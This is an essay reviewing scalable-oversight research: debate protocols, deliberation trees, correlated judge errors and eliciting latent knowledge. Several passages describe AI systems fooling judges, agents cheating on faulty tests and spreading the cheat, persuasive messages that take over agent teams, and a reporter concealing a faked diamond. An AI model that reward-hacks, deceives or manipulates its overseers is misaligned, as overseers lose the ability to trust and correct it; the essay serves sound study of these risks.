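Chen and colleagues suggest making conclusions more robust by rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer from several people. This reduces the judges' own errors, but it doesn't make a long chain of steps less sensitive. Suppose ten steps all have to hold and five people judge each one. Three wrong judgements out of the fifty still overturn the conclusion if they concern the same step, so ρ is 50/3, or about 17, compared with 10 for the steps alone. Three separate ten-step arguments, each sufficient on its own, leave ρ at 10. If the conclusion is false, all three contain a mistake, but Bob still has to find one among ten steps. He would do better if Alice replaced the chain with many pieces of evidence that each bear directly on the conclusion.

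In 2025 Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a proof, using von Neumann's voting method, that enough independent evidence at the leaves makes a stable argument possible. The proof was for the earlier definition of stability, and they noted that a judge would also need some reason to believe the evidence was independent.

Barnes was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should change people's views much on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, because rejecting everything suspicious doesn't help anyone recognise honest arguments. She pointed out that stability excludes mathematical proofs and any other argument that needs every step.

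Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, where high sensitivity does no harm, and use debate for the rest. But the claim that 200 hazards are all under control usually can't be proved this way.

It is also unclear how often stable arguments exist where the theory would allow them. The researcher Jacob Pfau proposed testing this with questions about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The debaters would see the proof but the judge would not, so the debaters would have to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear. Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence would look like in this case.

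### Experiments so far

Li and colleagues offer proofs but no experiments. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models with the older prover-estimator protocol. Two copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, played Alice and Bob, debating reading-comprehension questions about long passages. Stronger models replaced the human judge. Over about 100 rounds of training, Bob's accuracy stayed near 60 per cent, Alice's average reward stayed mostly negative, and her model hardly changed. Models with three and eight billion parameters showed no clear learning either.

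In a sample transcript, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and Bob gave nearly all of them a probability close to 50 per cent. Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural, and that the protocol's incentives don't turn into something models can learn. But they list small models, shallow trees and a lack of training in how to split questions among their limitations, so the experiment can't show which of these caused the failure. They tried to reflect the stability requirement by taking a majority vote over repeated checks of each leaf, which makes the judge more consistent but doesn't make the conclusion less sensitive to its parts. They planted no hidden flaws, so the experiment could not test whether the protocol handles obfuscated arguments.

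Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, point out that a winning honest strategy can exist without the debaters being able to find it. They construct a problem that debaters can never learn by opposing each other, but can learn after a fixed number of mistakes if they cooperate. They also show that, for some problems that take d mistakes to learn from a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts from the judge force a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, k wrong labels need not cause many more than k mistakes in the long run.

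Simpler debates have had more success in training. A model that learns from an AI judge's ratings also learns to fool the judge, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton of Google DeepMind report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) that adding an opponent reduces this. They used ordinary debate, with no limit on sensitivity, and left for future work the tasks that have no automatic check, where better oversight would be most valuable.

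## Errors that all the answerers share and errors that spread

Voting corrects slips, because people who slip independently rarely do so on the same question. It doesn't correct mistakes that every copy of Hugh makes. If he believes that a faulty statistical test is valid, all his copies will approve it.

In the tree with 243 leaves, each person again answers 1 per cent of the leaves wrongly, but some of these errors now come from questions that mislead everybody. The table gives the chance of at least one wrong leaf.

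| Errors that everybody shares | One person per leaf | Five people per leaf | A thousand people per leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 0.24% | practically 0% |
| One in twenty | 91% | 12% | 11% |
| Half | 91% | 70% | 70% |

Even if people share only one error in twenty, the majority of five voters is nearly fifty times as likely to be wrong as it would be if their errors were independent, and adding 995 more voters hardly reduces that risk.

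### Why separate voters make the same mistakes

A formula in *Odds Law* (2026) shows how little the extra voters add. If γ is the correlation between any two people's votes, n voters are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent ones, in the sense that the share of correct votes varies as much as it would among that many. The result never exceeds 1/γ. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten.

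A majority vote among many people can still be right if the shared cause of error leaves each person right more than half the time. In a noisy room, each person's chance of error might rise to 30 per cent. A majority of five voters would then be wrong 16 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 voters almost never. But if a convincing witness is lying, each person's chance of error might rise to 70 per cent, and the majority would be wrong 84 per cent of the time with five voters and almost always with 101.

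*Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that secret voting stops votes from influencing each other, but voters may still have the same evidence, concepts and working conditions. We can make their votes statistically independent by considering only cases in which all these shared influences are the same. But in some of those cases the evidence is misleading and most people are wrong, which violates the other assumption of Condorcet's theorem.

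Copies of one person are an extreme case, since they also share an education, prejudices and gaps in knowledge. Different people at the nodes would share less, but perhaps not much less. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 language models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average.

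Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, analysed 174,384 votes by 28 language models. Predictions that accounted for correlated errors fitted the committees' results better than predictions that assumed independent errors (an R² of 0.967 compared with 0.840, where 1 is a perfect fit). Adjusting the number of votes needed for approval, instead of always requiring a majority, reduced the loss from mistakes by about 16 per cent. But no threshold helps when all the voters make the same mistake. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) recommends examining the reasoning behind the votes as well as counting them, which can help if the auditor doesn't share the voters' mistake.

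### Letting a critic overrule some human answers

A debate can allow for shared errors if they are rare enough. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, assumes that human answers are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. If x is a question drawn at random from some distribution μ, the assumption is

P(the human answer to x is wrong) ≤ ε.

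As before, Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob that it is false. Bob now also chooses a set of questions on which he may overrule the human answer. He can include any questions, as long as a question drawn from μ has probability at most ε of being in the set.

If a false claim looks true only because of human errors, Bob can put exactly those errors in his set and correct them. But he can also replace right answers with wrong ones. So if both players are ideal, Alice wins exactly when her argument still holds despite errors on any fraction ε of the questions.

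For example, if there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1 per cent, Bob can overrule 100 answers. If Alice's conclusion depends on a single leaf, he can overrule it and win, even if the human answer was right. If she needs a majority of 300 leaves and 280 support her, he would have to overrule 130, so she wins. However, ε is a fraction of all the questions in μ, not just those in Alice's argument. With a million questions, Bob could overrule 10,000, including all 300 of hers.

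It is also unclear whether μ should be the distribution of questions that people normally receive or of those that reach them at the leaves once debaters have learned to play well. Irving warns that the two could be very different. People might be wrong on only 1 per cent of ordinary questions, but if trained debaters steered every debate towards that 1 per cent, every answer at the leaves could be wrong. Developers can find out which questions reach the leaves by watching the trained debaters, but they would still have to assume how often people get those questions wrong.

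Bob's set is far too large to write out. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start, called Cliff, and asking Cliff afresh about each question whether he rejects the human answer. Testing Cliff on random questions from μ shows whether he rejects too many. But Cliff may have to think through a great many cases in advance, and Irving doesn't know how to let him do this gradually as the debate goes on.

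Wei Dai raised two objections under the post. The first was that nobody can check ε by experiment for many of the questions that matter, because there are no known right answers to compare with the human ones. The second was that some questions may have no robust enough argument. He imagined replacing the human judge with an oracle that outputs whether any computer program will eventually stop. If Alice can't work out whether a program stops, she has to rely on the oracle's answers about that program and related ones. Those programs are a tiny fraction of all programs, so Bob can overrule every answer she needs. Wei Dai wasn't sure how relevant this comparison was to human judgement.

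Irving replied only to the first objection. He suggested that developers could sometimes estimate ε by getting more accurate answers from teams with more expertise and more time. They could also raise ε until the system stopped making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. He admitted that the second option "isn't amazing". It shows how much human error the system can guard against while still making progress on useful work, but not how much error there is. The first option can miss errors too, because a team will confirm a wrong answer if its members share the mistaken belief behind that answer.

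Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought human error needed a much more complex theory. In his view, some causes of error lead to mostly random mistakes, while others, such as manipulation, lead to predictable ones.

### Judges who look for confirmation

People who check an answer from a system they trust may also err predictably. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) begins by reanalysing data from Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). In the 2022 study, people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. This seemed to show that people can get good answers from an unreliable model by questioning it.

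The transcripts suggest a simpler explanation. On 399 factual questions, participants sent the model an average of 4.52 messages when their final answer was right and 5.60 when it was wrong. They did best when they sent none. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations. The pattern didn't appear in a second task, which involved stories too long to read in the time allowed.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the factual questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. Somebody who knows 40 per cent of the answers and guesses among four options otherwise will score 55 per cent. If a model is right 70 per cent of the time, on familiar and unfamiliar questions alike, this strategy scores

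0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.82.

This strategy does better than either the person or the model could alone, even though the person never has to judge whether the model is right about anything unfamiliar. Once the model can correctly answer every question the person can, the strategy amounts to accepting all its answers.

The researchers then ran two experiments with questions that had two possible answers. In the first, 192 people each answered four questions after talking to GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75 per cent of the time. Participants did significantly worse, at 69 per cent. Those who also saw the model's arguments for both answers were right 73 per cent of the time.

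In the main experiment, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation involving Lojban, an invented language. They first stated how likely each answer was, then saw GPT-4's answer and revised their estimate. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final estimate. Half also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. They all knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always; its score was 75 per cent.

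Participants with the list were right 73 per cent of the time and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the first 67 participants, those with the list did significantly worse. After roughly 1,700 hours of research, both groups did about as well as if they had accepted all of GPT-4's answers. On average, the research made them more confident in those answers, including the wrong ones, though less so for those. One participant found nothing that "specifically disputed" the model's answer and concluded that it had to be correct. Experts who looked at the questions GPT-4 got wrong thought that only 39 per cent of its suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer, so the lists were of limited use.

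Some of the added confidence may have been reasonable. If a model is usually right and a careful search finds no evidence against its answer, the answer is a little more likely to be correct than it seemed before the search. But a wrong answer from the model biases everyone who checks it toward the same error, so a vote among them would probably confirm it. Recchia and colleagues tested only simple methods, mostly on people without expertise, and they stress that we can learn little from their results about more elaborate methods such as debate.

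The person who combines the replies in a deliberation tree is in much the same position, since they know the replies are usually right. People lower down are better protected if their subtasks are self-contained, because they don't know which answer would suit the people above them.

### Evidence with a shared weakness

Shared errors can lead to a wrong conclusion even when nobody answering the lowest-level subquestions has made a mistake. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes ten research papers by AI agents, each with evidence that the next AI system isn't scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, they provide much less reassurance than ten independent papers would.

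Some illustrative numbers show how much less. Suppose that scheming seems as likely as not at first, and that each paper's result is twice as likely from an honest system as from a scheming one. If the results are independent, the odds against scheming rise to 2¹⁰ to 1, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1 per cent. But suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the theory is wrong, in which case a scheming system would pass all ten tests as easily as an honest one. The ten results together are then

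0.1 + 0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.101

times as likely from a scheming system as from an honest one, which makes the probability of scheming about 9 per cent. Ninety more papers based on the same theory would still leave it at about 9 per cent.

If a different person reads each paper, the person above them gets ten reassuring estimates and may never hear about the theory. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that methods such as debate don't solve this, because they assume that the answers to subquestions are easy to recombine. Here each answer is a probability, and the right conclusion depends on how the uncertainties are related.

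A group of papers can depend on each other even if no two of them seem related. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and makes three claims: that the first landed heads, that the second landed heads, and that the two match. Any two of these claims are independent, but together they settle the third.

Training can make the problem worse. If developers reward AI agents for research that human reviewers approve of, the agents will learn to avoid the errors that reviewers notice, but not the ones that every reviewer misses.

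One proposed remedy is to map how the pieces of evidence depend on each other, as engineers do in some safety arguments. Another is to have an AI agent write a few new studies that capture what the whole collection has found. A second agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from these studies alone, to test how much they captured. Reviewers could also read only a few key papers, but then they would have to trust whoever chose them.

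### Messages that people pass on

A wrong answer at a leaf can do harm only if the people above rely on it. Wentworth describes an error that people would pass up the tree themselves. Somebody far down ignores their question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, with an argument to back it up. If the argument is persuasive enough, each reader passes it on, whether or not the claim is true.

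The ten-by-ten tree has a billion people at its lowest level. If one in a million of them sends such a message, there are a thousand messages, and each has to get past eight readers to reach the top. Suppose ten of the messages are persuasive and each reader passes them on nine times out of ten, but passes on the other 990 only one time in ten. About four of the ten persuasive messages will reach the top, but the chance that even one of the other 990 will is about 1 in 100,000.

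None of this requires bad intentions. The messages that spread through the tree are the ones people pass on, and people may pass on a message because it is true, or because it alarms or flatters them. Wentworth adds that even well-meaning people tend to leave out evidence against their own answers, which helps those answers spread. A rule that people must answer only the question they receive would stop the crudest messages, but not slanted answers to the right question.

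Shah agreed that this could become a major problem, but he didn't think there was good real-world evidence that it alone makes teams of agents not worthwhile. Wentworth doubted that such messages would cripple a society of his own copies, because the copies would be watching for them, though he wasn't confident. He would also be much more optimistic if the people in the tree could run experiments. An experiment can refute a persuasive claim no matter how many people have repeated it.

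### Protecting the group from dangerous arguments

Christiano worried about arguments that could turn Hugh against the people he is supposed to help. Reliability amplification, which combines several copies so that they can outvote a bad one, works if copies go wrong at random. But *Universality and security amplification* points out that if a clever argument can persuade one copy to sabotage the group, showing it to ten copies will persuade all ten. Christiano calls combining copies into a group that is harder to mislead than any one of them "security amplification".

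He proposes splitting up whatever comes in so that nobody sees enough of it to be misled. One person might judge only whether one statement follows from two others, without reading the whole argument. This protects the group if every piece is simpler than the simplest message that could mislead a person.

Christiano measures a message's simplicity by how likely a person picking questions at random would be to produce it. By his estimate, ten people could test about two million random questions a year. He would feel fairly safe assuming that none of 100 million random questions would mislead a careful person, but he would not feel safe assuming the same of 10³⁰. The ten-by-ten tree already has ten times as many leaves as the 100 million he considers fairly safe, and an attacker would not choose questions at random.

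He also recognised that a group might select for harmful patterns that spread among its members. He thought applying both kinds of amplification to groups as well as individuals would probably solve this, but he found the issue confusing and said the tools to analyse it were missing.

This kind of protection makes the group less capable. If no translator may see a whole French sentence, the translations get worse, and after enough rounds the group may know no French at all and have to recommend a dictionary instead of translating. Christiano thinks this may be acceptable if the group can still learn to use outside knowledge, including what human experts know. He later added that his proposed technique for splitting up inputs can't work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

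### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

Experiments with AI agents provide some related evidence about how bad behaviour spreads. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one faulty test rejected correct code. The instructions forbade them to tailor their code to the tests. Seven per cent of the agents that worked alone cheated. In teams, agents could read the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. Of those that had seen a cheat accepted by the automatic check, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that had seen only honest work.

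Rejecting the cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer approved just one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one of these cheats still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat than afterwards. Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

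Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. On the second, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and the rest 2 per cent. Part of this gap could have a shared cause, since a problem that leads one agent to cheat may lead its neighbours to cheat too. The smaller experiments are stronger evidence of spread, because Vaid controlled what the agents saw.

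Unlike people in separate branches of a deliberation tree, these agents saw each other's work. They were also breaking a rule they had read rather than making an honest mistake. One of the experiments comes closer to a tree. Within the same conversation, agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents who hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, it cheated 39 per cent of the time. Plain HCH also passes on only written answers, so it may limit this kind of influence. Strong HCH could bring it back, because its shared memory lets people in every branch read each other's work.

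Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, produced the kind of selection that Wentworth fears by repeatedly altering messages designed to spread from agent to agent and keeping the ones that spread best. Some took over whole teams of agents, but harmful messages generally did worse than harmless ones, and few got through an intermediary. A brief warning made agents almost immune. These results are encouraging for a deliberation tree, where a message from the bottom has to pass through many intermediaries, but a tree with a billion leaves would also produce far more messages to select from.

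## Whether the idealised tree would give answers worth imitating

If somebody could run HCH exactly, with as many perfect copies of Hugh as a question needs, developers would have a precise target for training, but it could still be the wrong one. The tree's answers are worth imitating only if a billion copies of Hugh working on the same question would, as a group, have the same good sense and good intentions as Hugh himself.

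### The case for the tree

Christiano's original post offers HCH as a substitute for a vague idea. The question "What would Hugh think if he were wiser and had more time?" has no definite answer until somebody specifies how he becomes wiser. The definition of HCH specifies this, so once we fix the person, the time limit and the rules for ending, every question has a definite answer, even if nobody can compute it.

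The tree also contains nothing except Hugh's own thinking. Ordinary training offers no such guarantee, because it can only reward what somebody can check. In a 2018 critique published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the example of a program that solves a Rubik's Cube but also makes the computer's memory send out mobile-phone signals. A test can show that the program solves the cube, but not that it does nothing else. An exact copy of a trustworthy person has no such extras. Yudkowsky finds this idea exciting, although he rejects Christiano's plan as a whole.

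It is less clear that HCH captures what Hugh would "really" want. Christiano doesn't think one can simply read off a person's values. One has to combine the person with a way of deliberating, and the result depends on which way one chooses. He expects that he would reach somewhat different values by writing than by talking to himself, but that such differences would be largest at the start and shrink as deliberation goes on. If they do shrink, it matters little that HCH is only one of many ways of deliberating. If they persist, HCH describes one of several enlightened Hughs, and we need a reason to prefer that one.

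### Good intent as an induction

The argument that the tree would be on our side works like a proof by induction, which establishes a claim for one case and then shows that each case leads to the next:

1. A single person who answers a question alone is trying to help whoever asked it.
2. If all the helpers a person consults are trying to help, then the person and the helpers together form a system that is trying to help.
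3. A tree of any depth is therefore trying to help.

The second premise has to hold at every level, so even small losses of good intent could add up. Christiano addressed this in *Corrigibility* (2017). He had been writing as if each system in the chain had to be benign, meaning that it follows the person's preferences, but decided that he should have been arguing for corrigibility instead. A corrigible system, in his broad sense, helps people find out whether they built the right system, correct their mistakes, stay informed and remain in control.

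Corrigibility may be easier to preserve because it can be self-correcting. A system that has picked up a distorted version of Hugh's values would normally pass the distortion on to any system it helps to build. But a corrigible system with the same distortion can still predict that Hugh would want it removed. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of a balance beam, because a small stumble in a ravine does no lasting harm.

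A simple model shows how much difference this could make. Suppose that each level of the tree adds an error of size a to its values but also corrects a fraction c of the error it inherits. The error then changes from one level to the next according to

xₙ₊₁ = (1 − c)xₙ + a.

If each level adds an error of 1 (a = 1) and nothing is corrected, the error after a hundred levels is 100. If each level also corrects a fifth of the error it inherits, the total never exceeds 5. Suppose a system stops seeking correction once its error passes 10. With correction, the tree stays within that limit unless a single step adds an error of more than 6. Christiano likewise thinks that corrigibility lets us treat failures as separate events instead of worrying about every slight deviation.

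The model assumes that the correction exists. Stuart Armstrong criticised the idea the following year in *The limits of corrigibility* (2018). In the comments, Christiano agreed that if there was a useful concept of this kind, it had "definitely not been pinned down yet". He also didn't know of a training method that would ensure it. He later said that one of the two interesting questions was whether people can combine several agents into a stronger one without introducing new optimisation that resists correction. This question is the second premise of the induction, and he could see why somebody might think it contained the whole problem.

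### When the definition has several solutions

The induction starts at the leaves, so it needs a tree that has leaves. Write H(q, M) for the answer Hugh gives to question q when he can consult a machine M. The definition of HCH then requires that

M(q) = H(q, M) for every question q.

If Hugh always passes a certain question on unchanged and repeats the reply, a machine that answers "yes" to it and one that answers "no" both satisfy this equation.

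The commenter cousin_it pointed out a more sinister solution. Suppose that a text, u, affects its readers so strongly that they reply to any question with u, and that Hugh always consults the machine before answering. A machine that answers u to everything then satisfies the definition, because each copy of Hugh reads u and writes u. Nobody has to invent the text, since each copy gets it from another copy further down, without end. The copies might also share a groundless conviction, such as that God exists but nobody can communicate the proof.

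Christiano agreed that somebody would have to rule out bad solutions like these, and he would not count on a method "magically finding the answer".

Kennaway's rule that Hugh may ask only smaller questions is enough. Suppose that two machines both satisfy the definition but disagree somewhere, and consider a smallest question on which they disagree. Hugh's subquestions are all smaller, so both machines give him the same replies, and he gives the same answer in both cases. The machines therefore agree on that question after all. (This assumes that Hugh always does the same thing in the same situation.)

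The rule must hold even after Hugh has read something that affects his judgement, so it is safer not to rely on his self-control. Each question could include a count of the levels remaining, and the machine could stop answering once the count reaches zero. The ten-by-ten tree has a limit like this, so it has only one solution.

In such a tree, u can appear only if some copy of Hugh writes it without first reading it. The remaining problem is the risk that persuasive messages spread up the tree. The objection is therefore serious for HCH as Christiano first defined it, but it has a simple remedy. However, a tree with only one solution can still give bad answers.

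### Reasoning that no member understands

Yudkowsky's main objection is to the second premise, that helpful parts make a helpful whole. He uses a variation on a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a person who understands no Chinese sits in a closed room and gives sensible replies to Chinese messages by following written rules in English. If the room as a whole can understand something that the person inside does not, then the person's good character has no obvious way to affect what the room does, just as the person can't order the food they like from a Chinese restaurant.

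Christiano had described to Yudkowsky a tree in which people live for a single day and pass around other people's phone numbers, and nobody sees the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". A tree with such pointers can carry out any computation, so its members could in principle run a program that has its own aims. If a billion people each multiply two numbers for a neural network that gives advice on how to run a bank, none of them can tell which number would make the advice better, even if they are all kind, honest and free to write down a different one.

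Yudkowsky also asked for a plausible account of how such a tree would reach an advanced idea. His test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses the curvature of the error without writing out the full table of curvatures, which would have a million million entries for a network with a million adjustable numbers. He chose it because no simple metaphor explains it well enough for somebody without calculus to use it. The people in the tree start the day knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. He didn't see how they could invent the method unless they were blindly running a program that understood it for them.

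This resembles the objection about calculus and general relativity, but it concerns safety. A large enough tree might find the method, but its members still couldn't judge whether somebody was using it for good or ill.

Christiano replied that he was not assuming that every system made of aligned parts is aligned. In his view, a system turns against people because something in it optimises for the wrong thing. He therefore wanted to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation internally, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without introducing harmful optimisation, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning agents can carry out harmful optimisation together, and that amplification works only if the agents can become more capable without it.

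This reply replaces the second premise with a narrower one, which Yudkowsky's example does not refute. But the people in the tree must then be able to recognise harmful optimisation, which may start with someone trying to help. That person might ask for a thousand plans and keep the one that the other copies rate most highly. Searching a thousand plans may do no harm, but searching a billion billion could turn up a plan that gets high ratings because it exploits a weakness in how Hugh reads. Yudkowsky expects that something much smarter than the people rating it would learn to manipulate them, because people "are not secure systems".

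He made a related point with the board game Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo could improve by searching ahead and learning from the results, because the rules of Go define who has won. Suppose instead that a network's moves get somewhat better the longer it runs, and developers train a new network to produce the old one's final moves immediately. If the old network's play stops improving at some point, repeating the process will not get past that point, and there is no outside check on whether the moves are good. Similarly, a tree of Hughs can only approach whatever Hugh would eventually conclude. Christiano accepted that amplification does no better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He did not consider this a strong objection, because he expects people eventually to reach good enough answers to the questions we face, even if each person has only a short time.

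Yudkowsky granted that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos could do good things, but he doubted the same of people who each have one day. He is also generally suspicious of using a long series of small steps to cross a large gap that nobody could cross directly. A defender of the approach answered that each new system is only slightly smarter than the trusted system overseeing it. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, guessed that Yudkowsky would say that a trustworthy system with an IQ of 199 would be very useful for building one with an IQ of 200, but that we are unlikely to get the IQ-199 system.

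Christiano agreed that any safe method of amplification could probably also produce a safe AI system directly, though this would take enormous resources. He called this a great reason to expect amplification to be hard. His best guess was that this was half of their disagreement, and that the other half was whether training can guarantee anything about a system's worst behaviour.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano settled whether the tree's answers would be worth imitating. Yudkowsky showed that the good intentions of the people in the tree are not enough to make its answers reflect those intentions, and Christiano named a condition under which they might be. A capable tree's ability to meet that condition depends largely on whether people can split hard thinking into steps they understand, which Christiano identified as the point of dispute. He proposed finding simple tasks on which his and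 Yudkowsky's intuitions differed and using those tasks as tests.

### A careful tree and a capable one

Hugh can guard against reasoning that nobody understands by refusing to rely on it, but Christiano recognised from the start that this caution makes the tree less capable. In a 2018 interview he gave the example of an AI system that proposes a particle accelerator design and supports it with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse. If they always refuse, they permanently give up many things the system could do for them.

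A tree may be able to follow arguments that one person can't, which makes the choice less stark. But some arguments will be too hard for any given tree, and a guarded Hugh rejects all of them, sound or not. This is tolerable if rejecting a design only means a slower accelerator. But if a rival company accepts such designs and most of them work, the careful company may fall behind. Christiano wants AI systems that are both safe and competitive, so for him this disadvantage is part of the problem to solve.

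### Questions outside Hugh's experience

The first premise of the induction may also be false. Wei Dai doubts that people are safe judges of questions far from anything they know. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and people may too. Hugh learned his sense of fairness among people who live for decades and have one vote each. Suppose he has to decide whether a million copies of one mind, each existing for a day, should have a million votes. He will try to help but may still answer badly, and consulting other copies of Hugh may not help because they all have the same sense of fairness.

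Christiano partly shares this doubt, and his proposal to split up each input might protect Hugh from a long text written to confuse him. It helps less with the question about voting, which is strange but fits on one line. Splitting that question into familiar ones might help, if Hugh can find any that settle it.

There is also some doubt about whether many short sittings can replace long reflection on questions like this. In an online discussion of AI helpers, a commenter imagined that a person's thinking relies on a hidden state s, which the person can't describe and which changes as they think. A hidden process F takes the state and the current thought x and produces a new state and a new thought:

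(s₁, x₁) = F(s₀, x₀), and then (s₂, x₂) = F(s₁, x₁).

The commenter suggested that F could stand for philosophical deliberation. The example also applies to an exact HCH tree. The first copy of Hugh can write down x₁ and pass it on, but he can't pass on his new state, s₁. The next copy starts in the original state and computes F(s₀, x₁), which may be quite different from F(s₁, x₁). If it is, a tree of any size would fail to reproduce what Hugh would think after a year of reflection.

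This weakens the claim that HCH shows what Hugh himself would conclude if he had more time, but it doesn't prove that the tree's answer is worse. A year alone with a difficult question can make people wiser, but it can also make them obsessive, and a fresh copy of Hugh may notice that an argument has gone wrong.

### Universality

Even if no single copy of Hugh understands a piece of reasoning, the tree as a whole might be able to explain it when asked. In 2019 Christiano tried to define how much a tree would have to know to be a safe overseer. He called this condition ascription universality and thought the safety of iterated amplification largely depended on whether HCH satisfied it.

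A tree oversees a computation C with only slightly more computing power than C has. The tree is universal if it is better informed than C, for every C and every reasonable interpretation of what C "believes". For example, if C is a trained network that designs computers, and it proposes one with a hidden back door that would work, the tree should know about the back door.

It is hard to say exactly what "better informed" means. The tree can't be more accurate on every question, since even somebody who learns a true fact will sometimes change their mind in the wrong direction. Christiano therefore brings in an outside observer. Write E for the observer's expectations and E_A for the tree's. The tree's beliefs dominate those of C if

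E[X | Φ] = E[E_A[X] | Φ]

for every bounded quantity X and every reasonably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. For example, suppose an engineer learns that the tree puts the chance of a back door at 5 per cent, while C's internal workings suggest 90 per cent. If the tree dominates C in the engineer's eyes, the engineer's own estimate will be about 5 per cent.

This condition is very demanding. One of Christiano's examples is a computation that makes good predictions by simulating every atom in a room where Alice and Bob are talking. A universal tree has to work out what Alice and Bob think from the positions of the atoms. This requires a hypothesis that connects atoms with people, and the tree has to find one without using much more computing power than the simulation. Christiano was more worried about computations that work in practice for reasons nobody can state, and the case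 of Ramanujan raises the same difficulty.

Universality also depends on the observer. The tree has to know everything the observer knows, so Christiano could regard a debate he judged himself as universal, but not one judged by Alice, unless he believed she knew everything he knew. Limiting Hugh to short, safe inputs makes this worse, because he loses any knowledge he can use only when he sees a lot of material at once. The tree would then have to count as universal from the viewpoint of someone who also lacks that knowledge.

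When a commenter asked why anyone should trust such a viewpoint, Christiano compared it to learning that an AI system would seem safe to a person who didn't know much chemistry. The system might still cause a chemical disaster that a chemist would have foreseen, but he thought we should be pretty happy overall. He also called this an artefact of a deficient definition, which he expected to change. A later attempt to rewrite the definition avoided the word "belief", because Christiano had used it 60 times and not always with the same meaning.

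### Why Christiano stopped relying on the tree

By 2020 Christiano thought it not very plausible that amplification or debate could solve the problem alone, however far developers scaled them up, because AI systems will learn things that we can't get them to tell us. We can check a prediction of what Alice will say next, so developers can train a model to make such predictions. To predict well, the model may need a detailed picture of what she is thinking, but nobody can check a report about that. If developers reward reports that sound right, the model may learn to work out which answer would please them most. He expected amplification to eventually run into knowledge of this kind that the tree never produces.

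He thought this could matter a great deal in practice. A company that based every decision on easily measured results would use up whatever it didn't measure, such as its code quality and its customers' goodwill. People who could rely only on what they can check might likewise lose out to AI systems that used everything they had learned. Even so, he considered iterated amplification by far the best concrete strategy to scale up, and he knew of no other approach that solved the problem.

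A year later, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) focused on this problem. It describes an AI system that operates a building that protects a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan and carries out plans whose predicted video looks good to people. One such plan might replace the diamond with a fake. The system must in some sense represent the swap to predict the video correctly, so developers train a second part of it, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

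People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. On those cases, a reporter that reports the information in the model gives the same answers as one that predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when a plan is sophisticated enough to fool people, which is when the answer matters most.

An HCH tree might help by supplying correct answers for harder cases. Christiano and colleagues assume that amplification and debate work as well as anybody could hope, but argue that this is still not enough. The model acquired its knowledge by gradient descent, which trains a network by making many small adjustments to it. The tree acquires knowledge much as scientists do, by proposing explanations that people can follow. These processes are so different that the tree might need far more computing power to learn the same facts. Their example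 is a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training it might take much less computing power than training a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. If the tree doesn't have enough computing power to learn some fact about electronics, and a plan uses that fact to fool the camera, the reporter may answer that the diamond is safe.

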